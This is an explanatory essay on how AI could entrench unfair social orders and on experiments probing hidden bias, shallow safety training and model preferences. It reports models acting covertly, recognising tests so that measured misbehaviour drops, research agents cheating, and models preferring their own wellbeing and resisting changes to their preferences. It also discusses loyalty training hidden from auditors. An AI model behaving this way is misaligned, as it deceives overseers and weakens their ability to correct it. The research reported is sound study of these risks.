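People have usually had some way to push back against a government or company that ignores their interests. They can vote, strike, move away or rebel, and their rulers need many of them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Tyrants also eventually die. The best case for fearing an unfair order more than an indifferent AI is that AI could remove all of these limits, so an injustice that would once have lasted decades might last as long as humanity does. This case also needs fewer new assumptions than the five-step argument for extinction, because many people throughout history have wanted to rule others, and several routes to a permanent unfair order don't require an AI to have goals.

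### Seizing power with obedient machines

Suppose the Northern party that told the health ministry to count each Southerner as half a patient expects to lose the next election, and its leader decides to cancel the vote. Today she would need officers to pass on illegal orders, soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the country running, and any of them could refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. A ruler therefore can't do too much harm to the part of the population those people come from.

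AI could gradually end a leader's dependence on human cooperation. A government might first replace soldiers, police and officials with AI systems because they cost less and rival countries are doing the same. The leader might then openly demand, on grounds of national security, that the systems obey her instead of the law, or a few engineers might secretly train them to be loyal to her in a way that auditors can't detect. If she then cancelled an election, there would be no human soldiers or officials to refuse her orders, and AI surveillance could identify the organisers of protests before the protests began.

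The machines in this story do what their owner intends. Better control over AI would therefore make the coup easier, unless developers also got the systems to refuse illegal orders. But the leader needs human accomplices early on, to build the systems or to ignore what she is doing, and a rival group with equally capable AI could resist her. So the danger is greatest when one small group has far more capable AI than everyone else. A coup in one country would also leave the rest of the world outside her control, at least at first.

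### Values that nobody can revise

Dictatorships often end when the dictator dies and the successors quarrel. An AI doesn't age, and its owners can make exact copies of it, so it could enforce the same rules for centuries. Bostrom expects an AI to resist changes to its objective, and his reason applies as much to an AI that gives Southerners half weight as to one that makes paperclips. Writers on the long-term future call it "value lock-in" when one set of values becomes dominant and nobody can revise it afterwards.

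Even well-meaning people could make an unfair society permanent. If a well-meaning ruler in medieval Europe had fixed society's values for ever, those values would probably have included condemning homosexuality. People today may hold views that their descendants would find equally shocking, and an AI that learned its values from today's laws and records would learn those views too. If the health ministers had counted only registered citizens as patients and people noticed the mistake a hundred years later, they might be unable to correct it.

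Some lock-in would be welcome, such as a permanent end to slavery, so the worry is about fixing too much too early. Lock-in also requires an AI whose objective stays in place, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can achieve this. If they are right, a ruler's values wouldn't last, though whatever the AI ended up pursuing might.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Institutions could stop serving people even if nobody seizes power or chooses bad values. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they fail if they neglect people too badly. The second reason is easy to overlook because every known society has depended on people in this way.

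For over a century, about 60% of national income in the United States has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Firms sell what people want because people have money to spend, which they earn mainly by working. If AI can do nearly all of that work more cheaply, the money no longer goes mainly to workers, and firms start to serve whoever has it instead. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't. Young people see less point in training for jobs that AI will soon do, which speeds up the change. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages wouldn't show that workers were safe.

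In the health budget example, suppose the South has mines. The state keeps Southern hospitals open partly because it needs healthy miners, whose wages it taxes. Once machines run the mines, the hospitals no longer help bring in revenue, and the next finance minister closes some of them, even without any prejudice against Southerners. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison suggests that states would become less accountable as machines replaced workers, but not by how much, because even a rentier state needs people to run it.

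Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that ruins its believers tends to lose them and die out. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, a destructive ideology could spread without a healthy community of believers.

The obvious remedies can make people more dependent. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Governments have had to listen to their citizens partly because they relied on their taxes. Under this scheme, the government would hardly need its citizens, so it would have less reason to listen to them, even as they came to depend on its payments. Companies that profit from automation would also have more and more money to influence laws and public opinion.

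Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI do what its designers intend wouldn't prevent this, because institutions as a whole could drift into indifference to people even if every AI inside them followed its instructions. This makes it hard to separate the two feared failures, unfair societies and human extinction. An economy that stops serving Southern miners looks discriminatory, but if it later stops serving Northern lawyers for the same reason, the discrimination was the first stage of a wider failure.

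### Small harms that add up

People usually picture an AI catastrophe as one event. The philosopher Toby Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this with what she calls the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from. Climate change is somewhat similar, since each emission is minor but the total may not be.

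She breaks the process into steps. A disturbance starts in one system, such as an error in a trading program. It spreads to systems that depend on the first and grows as they build on the faulty output. Past some threshold, the whole network changes suddenly, the way glass shatters under rising pressure.

Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs. People censor themselves because they assume somebody is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A healthy society might cope with any one of these problems, but this society faces all of them at once.

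Kasirzadeh builds the scenario from harms that ethics researchers already study, which supports her view that the two research communities have more in common than they think. The scenario gives weaker support to the claim that bias in particular is the main danger. Her five headings are manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilisation, and the infringement of rights. Prejudice appears mainly as something that propagandists inflame. She also does not settle how to set the critical threshold, and without one it is hard to tell a damaged society from one close to collapse.

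Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In both accounts, he argues, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas people in the past have interpreted new technologies, organised against them and changed their course. He borrows the image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

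This criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions citizens who resist surveillance, though in her account their resistance leads governments to watch them more closely. Jedlička is right that neither work shows why resistance must lose. But he also thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology exists, just as a rumour can bring down a sound bank.

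### Bias that compounds

An AI can also deepen an old injustice without anyone intending it. Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society*, describe a loop in which a biased AI's decisions shape the world and developers train the next AI on records of that world. In one of their examples, a program leads courts to give one group longer sentences. Members of that group then find it harder to return to normal life, and more of them may commit new crimes. The next program learns from those crimes and becomes more biased. An auditor who compared its predictions with later events might find them accurate, because the earlier sentences helped cause those events.

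Several biased systems could reinforce one another. If one group gets worse medical care, its children may do worse at school and later get worse jobs. If a lending program then refused them loans, the refusal would look justified.

Bohdal and colleagues offer a toy model in which bias compounds like interest on a debt. Each round of training multiplies the bias by an amplification rate, β, so bias stays the same when β is 1 and grows when β is above 1. At a β of 1.1, bias would more than double in eight rounds, and at 0.9 it would fall by more than half. The researchers expect β to be above 1 in typical cases, because some studies have found that models make more biased decisions than the ones in their training data.

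A gap can't keep growing at a constant rate for long. Suppose a lender approves 60% of Southern applicants and 80% of Northern ones. If that gap of 20 percentage points grew by a tenth each generation, it would pass 100 points, the maximum possible, after 17 generations. It would have to level off before then, perhaps because the lender was already refusing every Southerner or because somebody had intervened.

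If nobody intervenes in the story, institutions find it hard to withdraw the AI because they have built their procedures around it or can't hire enough staff to replace it. The groups it harms protest, and some turn to violence. Their anger, combined with other strains such as food prices that rise as the climate changes, could lead to civil wars in many countries and endanger civilisation. Bohdal and colleagues point to Syria, where a severe drought may have contributed to the 2011 uprising and the long war that followed.

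The evidence gets weaker at each step. Audits have found bias in many deployed systems, and there is some evidence that models amplify the bias in their data. But Bohdal and colleagues don't follow any real system through several generations to measure β, and they call for a new science of "iterative bias amplification" to do so. They support the step from biased AI to revolt by pointing out that inequality has helped cause revolts before, as in France in 1789. Syria shows that several strains together can lead to a long war, but AI wasn't one of them. The last step, from unrest in many countries to the end of civilisation, is speculation. They think people can avoid the worst outcomes with care and more research.

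Unfair AI systems might also endanger humanity more slowly, without causing riots. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argued that problems of fairness, accountability and transparency could threaten humanity's survival if AI came to have far greater effects across the world, just as badly governed human institutions can endanger the public. They wrote that many of these problems don't directly endanger anyone's physical safety, and that the AI systems of the time were too limited to threaten humanity's survival. They also held that an AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent, or even as capable as a person, to threaten humanity's existence. If so, the danger from a biased system could depend more on how much of the world it affects than on how intelligent it is.

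### Does a factional order assume that somebody solved alignment?

People who expect extinction can fairly reply to much of this that an AI needs a very specific objective to keep Northerners rich and Southerners poor for a thousand years. It has to recognise Northerners, care whether they flourish and go on caring however much it learns. A team that can't make a superintelligence value everyone equally shouldn't expect to make it value half of them. On this view, a dictator who told a superintelligence to favour the North would die along with everyone else. This explains how somebody could rank an AI that merely reproduced American racism among the best 0.01% of outcomes.

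The objection is strong if steering an AI either fully succeeds or fully fails, but it might partly succeed. Companies mostly train AI to carry out tasks the way their customers want, which takes much less than a full account of what people value. A reliably obedient system could run a dictator's police force without any view about what the future should contain. Partial success could also leave an AI with some concern for people but not enough for all of them. In the example based on Wang and Huang's model, the result was unfair but not fatal.

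A regime that only partly controlled its AI systems would be insecure, though. A leader in a hurry to seize power has to put AI systems in charge of the army before anyone has properly checked them. If they turn out to have other objectives, she has already given them most of what they need to take over. An attempted coup therefore makes rule by a faction more likely and may also make rule by an AI more likely.

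An AI could also pick up a discriminatory objective from its data, without anyone intending it. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that language models learn the whole range of ways in which people deal with one another, including friendship and fair exchange but also hierarchies, colonial treaties and contracts that one side couldn't refuse. In their account, training on human feedback makes the cooperative patterns more prominent without erasing the rest, so coercion can return when the stakes are high and one side has most of the power. This is a conceptual argument about coercion. It would extend to racial or regional prejudice only if models store prejudice in a similar way, which experiments would have to test.

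Greater intelligence should correct the prejudices an AI learned by accident if they are false beliefs, but not if they are part of its objective. Poor records from Southern hospitals, for example, might lead an AI to believe that Southern patients respond badly to treatment. A superintelligence would probably discover that this was false. But if its objective counts a Southern patient's recovery at half the value of a Northern one's, no medical discovery would show that to be a mistake, and greater intelligence should make the AI more effective at acting on that bias.

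The harm could also come before superintelligence. The processes that Kasirzadeh, Kulveit and colleagues, and Bohdal and colleagues describe need only capable systems in wide use, so nobody has to give a superintelligence any values. This answers the objection about severe injustice, but not about permanence. If somebody later built an indifferent superintelligence, it would end the unfair order by killing everyone. The order could last only if its rulers learned to control a superintelligence or stopped everyone, including themselves, from building one. A state with near-total surveillance might be able to prevent its construction, but it would have to do so indefinitely and in every country.

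### When an unfair order is an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe doesn't have to kill anyone. Bostrom's definition, which Kasirzadeh quotes, includes the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential. An unfair social order would therefore qualify only if nobody could undo it and it deprived humanity of a very large part of what it could have had.

Permanent unfairness can pass the first test and fail the second. With the logarithmic curve from the health budget, giving the South only a third of the money reduces total welfare by as much as destroying about 6% of the money and sharing the rest equally. If the South's share falls to an eleventh, the loss is equivalent to destroying about 43%. The equivalent loss exceeds half only when the South gets less than about 7%. By this measure, a permanently unfair society would have to be extremely unfair to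 destroy most of humanity's prospects.

Many people would reject this calculation because they think no amount of Northern comfort can make up for Southern oppression. The calculation also assumes that only the division of resources goes wrong. An order that nobody can revise would preserve its other mistakes too, including any that nobody has noticed yet, and those might do far more harm than the unequal division.

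Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people remain as well off as they are now, or better, but lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. They regard even this as an enormous loss of potential, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards ends it had chosen. Someone who cares mainly about comfort and safety might not see it as a catastrophe.

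### From an unfair order to extinction

Relative disempowerment could turn into what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet even their basic needs. AI businesses might outbid farmers for land and electricity, making food more expensive even as the economy grew quickly. Suppliers might stop making things that only people need, such as parts for water treatment plants, because serving machines was more profitable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same path, from widespread use of AI to job losses to people being unable to afford to survive. Because no single AI causes the harm and nobody intends it, much of the protection is likely to come late in the process, according to the paper, from managing how AI enters society and ensuring people's needs are met.

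The poor would die first, and for a time the result would look like extreme discrimination. Landowners and shareholders would still eat as long as courts and police enforced their rights. For everyone to die, the owners would also have to lose control, perhaps after letting AI systems manage their property for so long that they could no longer follow or overrule the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, which live inside a system they neither understand nor influence. The owners' loss of control is the least certain step, because they would have the most to lose and the most power to prevent it.

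War could lead to extinction more quickly. People who expected to be a permanent underclass would have little reason not to fight, and rulers who expected a revolt might attack first. If small groups could design deadly germs with AI, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, even a local uprising might kill people everywhere.

An unfair order could also miss a danger that began among the people it neglected. Suppose the health ministry's AI has closed most Southern clinics because it gives little weight to Southern patients, and a new disease starts to spread there. Fewer doctors are there to notice it, and officials are used to ignoring complaints from the South. By the time the first cases appear in Northern hospitals, it may be too late to contain the disease.

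## Experiments that corrected surface behaviour and then looked beneath it

In that last example, people die because an AI gives Southern patients too little weight. Developers who noticed the bias in time would probably try to train it away, so it matters how much of an unwanted trait such training removes. Nobody can measure this in a superintelligence, but several research teams have done something similar with language models. They take a model that developers have already trained to stop some bad behaviour, then test it in a way the training didn't cover.

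### Stated views and judgments of dialect

When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 favours words like "intelligent" and "brilliant". *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models' descriptions are as positive when race isn't mentioned. The researchers used texts in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, and in standard American English. One text begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the standard version begins "I am so happy". They asked each model what a person who says this tends to be like, and measured how likely it was to continue with particular adjectives.

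The researchers tested 12 models on 2,019 tweets paired with translations into standard English, so differences in meaning couldn't explain the results. They also tested the models on a set of unpaired tweets. GPT-4's top adjectives for speakers of the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that experiments had recorded in people since 1933. The researchers also tried Appalachian English and garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or odd spelling couldn't explain the pattern.

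Dialect also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical trials. When the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of the time if it was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. These gaps are less dramatic than the adjectives, but a court that relied on such a system would apply the same bias to every defendant.

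Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives that the models openly applied to African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference small enough to be chance. (The published article omits the first figure's minus sign. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), includes it, and the reported test statistic fits the negative value much better.) The gap between open and hidden attitudes grew because the open ones improved. Larger models also showed less open prejudice, but they showed more prejudice about dialect.

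The comparison covers one pair of models, which may differ in more than human feedback. The common feedback datasets also contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. So the comparison shows that correcting what a model writes about Black people doesn't automatically correct its prejudice against their speech, but not that this prejudice would survive a serious attempt to remove it.

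### A test with words

GPT-4 shows very little bias on ordinary bias tests. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave it questions that could be answered only by guessing from a stereotype, because they didn't include enough information. It correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

They then adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people sort words into groups. In their version, a language model gets a list of words such as "wonderful" and "agony" and has to write "black" or "white" after each. In one typical reply, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. A score of 1 means every answer follows the stereotype, and 0 means the answers are balanced. The researchers tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health,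 and found bias on 19. They varied the instructions and had a language model generate new word lists, so the result doesn't depend on a single phrasing.

The same models also made biased decisions. When GPT-4 had to recommend a Black candidate for one job and a White candidate for another, it was more likely to suggest the White candidate for executive and the Black candidate for secretary. The bias was weaker in decisions than in the word test, and the models declined about a fifth of the decision tasks.

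The word test has a weakness because black and white are also colours. A model might connect "black" with "agony" because people speak of black moods, without connecting it to Black people. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities. They compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after the training that aligns it with human values. Both versions had the same earlier training, so this is a cleaner comparison than GPT-3 with GPT-3.5.

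Alignment reduced the model's agreement with openly stated racial stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on the word test, where 50% would be unbiased, it raised the share of answers connecting "black" with negative words, guilt and weapons from 64.1% to 91.4%. When the test used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model gave the stereotyped answer only 38.5% of the time. It seemed to avoid the stereotype when the names made race obvious, but not when "black" could also mean a colour.

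Sun and colleagues then examined the internal activity of a smaller Llama 3 model. The aligned version mostly represented the ambiguous words as colours, while the version before alignment represented both meanings. They suggest that the model's safeguards start working only once it has represented the question as one about race. To test this, they recorded the activity that the words produce in an explicitly racial context and inserted it into the model during the word test. Biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the intervention worked best in the early stages of processing.

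This is good evidence that alignment taught the model to respond to a cue without changing the underlying association. It's weaker evidence of racial prejudice, since some of what remained may be ordinary colour symbolism. But colour symbolism can't explain the dialect results, and Bai and colleagues still found some bias when they used African names. If the health ministry's AI had the same flaw, it might treat patients from the North and South equally when their files named their region, but not when only their way of writing revealed it.

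### Newer models

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on newer models, most of them from 2025. They used fifteen stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study and ran each test 50 times, with and without letting the model reason in writing before it answered.

| Model family | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
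|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, the bias was still there in all four model families. Reasoning removed most of it in GPT and Claude but made no significant difference in Gemini or Llama. The GPT row compares two separate models, so other differences between them may have contributed to the reduction.

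Apsel and Jones also tested words unrelated to social groups, such as "cause", which is neutral but usually appears near words for bad things, like "damage" or "illness". Reasoning did not weaken these associations, as it should have if it simply made models rely less on which words occur together. Reasoning seems to let some models detect a stereotype and avoid it, but the association remains and can reappear when the model answers quickly.

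Prejudice about dialect has also persisted. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models and found that they associated sentences in African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative housing-related adjectives than sentences with the same meaning in standard American English. The pattern reversed in some contexts for Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige in Nigeria, even though its speakers share the nationality and race of Pidgin speakers. Some of the models' prejudice may therefore be about a dialect's status, and a correction aimed only at race would miss that.

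Models also vary in how well they adapt to dialect. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models assigned a higher probability to standard English continuations, even after a passage in African American English. Given two continuations of such a passage, Phi-4 picked the dialect one 40.1% of the time and Gemma-3 picked it 63.4% of the time. This suggests that the preference for standard English isn't inevitable, though the test measures which dialect a model predicts, not how it evaluates the speakers.

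### Safety training and the first few words

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested how far into a reply this training reaches by comparing safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with versions that lacked it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the researchers measured how differently the two versions would continue at each point in a harmful answer. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

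Those first tokens strongly affect whether a model goes on to refuse. When the researchers gave the safety-trained Llama harmful requests, 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then made the version without safety training begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", and its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Even without safety training, a model has learned from ordinary text that people who start by refusing usually go on refusing. Safety training can therefore greatly reduce harmful answers by teaching a model little more than an opening phrase.

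Qi and colleagues suggest why safety training mostly affects the start of a model's replies. People who write example answers don't normally give half of a harmful answer and then refuse. And once a model has learned to refuse at the start, it hardly ever produces the harmful passages that later training could penalise. The researchers therefore wrote examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. Training on these changed the model's behaviour further into its replies and often made its safety more robust, so the earlier training had a shallow effect because of its examples, not because of a limit on what training can do.

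The small change in the rest of the reply suggests a shallow correction. The early refusal doesn't, because people who object to a request also tend to say so at once. Even so, the models still had information about the harm in what they were writing, though it wasn't controlling their later words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the markers that normally open an assistant's turn partway through a harmful reply. The models' internal states at those markers indicated that the reply was harmful, and did so more clearly the longer the reply went on.

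*ShallowDefend* (2026) uses a newer method that trains the model to assess a request and reach an explicit decision before answering. The training changed the model's output throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision, but had little effect afterwards. The paper describes current safety training in general as shallow, but for this claim it cites Qi and colleagues, who tested models that are now several generations old.

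### Teaching principles instead of refusals

If a model has learned only how refusals begin, it might help more to teach it the reasons for refusing. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried something like this with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They wanted to reduce "scheming", in which a model secretly works against what its users or developers want. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that they trained the models to read written principles, including "no covert actions or strategic deception", and reason about them before acting.

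The researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. These fell about 30-fold, but it's hard to know how much of that improvement would carry over to real work, because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

Suppose a model acts covertly in 3% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. If training only taught it to recognise 29 out of 30 tests, where before it recognised none, the measured rate would fall from 3% to 0.1%. That is also a 30-fold drop, but the model would behave just as before whenever it thought nobody was testing it. If recognition instead rose from 20% to 60%, that would only halve the measured rate, so a 30-fold drop would mean that covert action in unrecognised tests had also become about 15 times rarer. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how often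 the model recognised tests before and after training, and how it behaved when it didn't.

Written principles could make this problem worse. A model that reviews a rule against deception before every task may become quicker to notice when someone is checking for deception. But the principles could also work as intended. A general rule about covert action covers situations that no list of refusals mentions, and a model that can apply it to a new case has learned more than the opening phrase of a refusal.

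Developers can go further and try to train a model's character. They hope that a model with a settled habit of honesty will be honest even in situations nobody described to it. A model can develop good character even if some bad associations remain. A judge who knows she is prejudiced against an accent, and corrects for it every time, treats defendants better than a judge who has never noticed the same prejudice in herself. The GPT and Claude models that avoided stereotypes by reasoning may be doing something similar. But this protects people only when the correction happens, and in the word test that depended on whether the model had a chance to reason first.

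### Ten failures that training did reduce

The best evidence that corrections can spread beyond the cases they target comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In this study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would fix ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, power seeking, social bias and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief). Each method used about half an hour of training on a single chip.

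For each failure, the agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. The researchers calculated what share of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one the training had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed half the gap on each of three benchmarks would score 50%, but one that closed 90% on two and nothing on the third would score zero. This gave the agents a reason to look for broad fixes.

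To test whether the methods generalised, Chen and colleagues kept back one benchmark for each failure, and the agents never learned that it existed. For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method improved on the untrained model on that benchmark. The researchers also ran conversations of up to five turns in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour, and the chosen methods helped with almost every failure at each length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had used.

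When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the fix didn't generalise. This fits the idea of patch resistance, since a narrow fix leaves many ways to fail elsewhere. But training against several measures of the same failure changed these models more widely. Work on an earlier automated agent supports this finding. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported that its agent had reduced sycophancy and political bias with very little human help.

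The agents also outperformed people. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic, where two of the study's three authors work or hold fellowships. The comparison favours the agents, because they tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best, while each of the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results. The agents were caught cheating in 2.4% of their attempts, though none of those attempts became a reported method.

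In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the early version's score in a conversational audit of all ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The researchers rejected any fix that made the model more aware of being tested, which directly addresses the difficulty in the anti-scheming study. However, the agent was trying to raise the audit score, so this was a weaker test of generalisation than the benchmarks the other agents never saw.

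Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Byrnes expects that kind of training to wear away whatever concern for people a model started with, and their results don't settle his prediction. Chen and colleagues also warn that their method works only on failures someone has already measured. The agent needs a score to improve, and prejudice about dialect had none until researchers thought to look for it.

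### What a passed test leaves open

A second test can prove that some of the trait survived, but not that it has gone. If a model behaves well in 300 independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual statistical bound. At that rate, a ministry that used the model for a million decisions a year would see about 10,000 failures. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use. After assessing cybersecurity incidents that involved its models, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release hadn't led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for those behaviours, which should help with similar cases.

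All these experiments also measured behaviour or internal activity in models that people can still test and retrain. None measured what a model would pursue if it could outthink its testers and choose from plans they had never imagined. They also didn't establish whether prejudice about dialect is more like holding a mistaken belief about the speakers, which a superintelligence would probably correct, or like giving their interests less weight, which it would keep doing.

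## Experiments on the values that trained models acquire

Several research teams have tested whether language models give some people's interests less weight by making the models choose between them. Others have trained a narrow fault into a model to see what else changed, or checked whether a model's mistakes follow any pattern. Models in these experiments have shown favouritism, open hostility and confusion, and neither side of the dispute made predictions that match all of these results.

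### Choosing between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed each of 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which one the model preferred, allowing only the answers "A" or "B". They also swapped the order of the options, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

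The researchers then looked for a utility function, which gives preferred outcomes higher numbers. Models don't always repeat their answers, so each outcome's utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model picks x over y is Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)), where Φ turns the scaled gap between the means into a probability. For example, if the means differ by 1 and both variances are ½, the model should pick the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time. A program adjusts the means and variances until these predictions match the model's answers as closely as possible. If no set of numbers fits well, the model has no consistent ranking.

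To compare how a model values lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people saved, N, and fitted the curve a ln N + b to the model's utilities for each country. Setting two countries' curves equal gives the number of lives in one country that the model treats as equal to one life in the other. GPT-4o treated one Japanese life as equal to roughly 10 American lives. It also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American ones. In a similar test, it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

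A rate of ten to one may not work like a wrong weight of a tenth, though it looks like one. Suppose two countries' curves have the same a, but b is 2.3 higher for Japan, enough to make one Japanese life equal ten American ones. Because b is a constant, it doesn't affect how much one more life adds. If saving a life costs the same in both countries, an AI that maximised the sum of the two curves would split its budget equally. It would favour Japan only when it had to save one group or the other.

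Larger models had more consistent preferences. A model is inconsistent if it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

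This trend gives some support to the five-step argument for extinction, which assumes that a superintelligence would pursue some objective consistently. The content of the preferences is harder to interpret. Larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, as Bostrom's argument would predict. But they also generally assigned lower utility to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, which is reassuring if they would act on that preference.

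Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, even in scenarios outside the training data, so training can change at least some of these preferences.

### When the question changes

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that GPT-4o ranked nationalities only because earlier researchers had made it choose. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison.

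This doesn't prove that GPT-4o values everyone equally, because a model trained to avoid prejudiced statements would also choose the midpoint. Its predecessor GPT-4 passed ordinary bias tests but showed covert prejudice on other tests. Which of the two formats matters more depends on what the AI is doing. An AI dividing a health budget can give the regions equal shares, but it has no such neutral option when it assigns the last bed in intensive care.

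A reader who reran the original experiment found another problem with the wording. A model might be asked whether it prefers that 600 Christians or 500 Muslims be saved from a terminal illness, without being told that the other group will die. It could take this as a question about which piece of news is better. When the reader stated who would die under each option, GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7.

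The study's lead author replied that the researchers had meant to ask about states of the world, and that the new wording describes different states. The author agreed that the models have no single utility function, but said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. Reasoning had a similar effect on some models' stereotypes in the word test.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead varied the task during which the question was asked. They asked five models to choose between outcomes, either with no other task or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Across contexts, the largest exchange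 rate for the typical pair of outcomes was 2.47 times the smallest, and the amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life nearly doubled.

Some of the changes affected decisions that safety researchers care about. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context of the five models, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least. This doesn't contradict the finding that larger models are more consistent, because Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked their questions in one setting. A model could have a clear ranking within each setting even if its rankings differ between settings.

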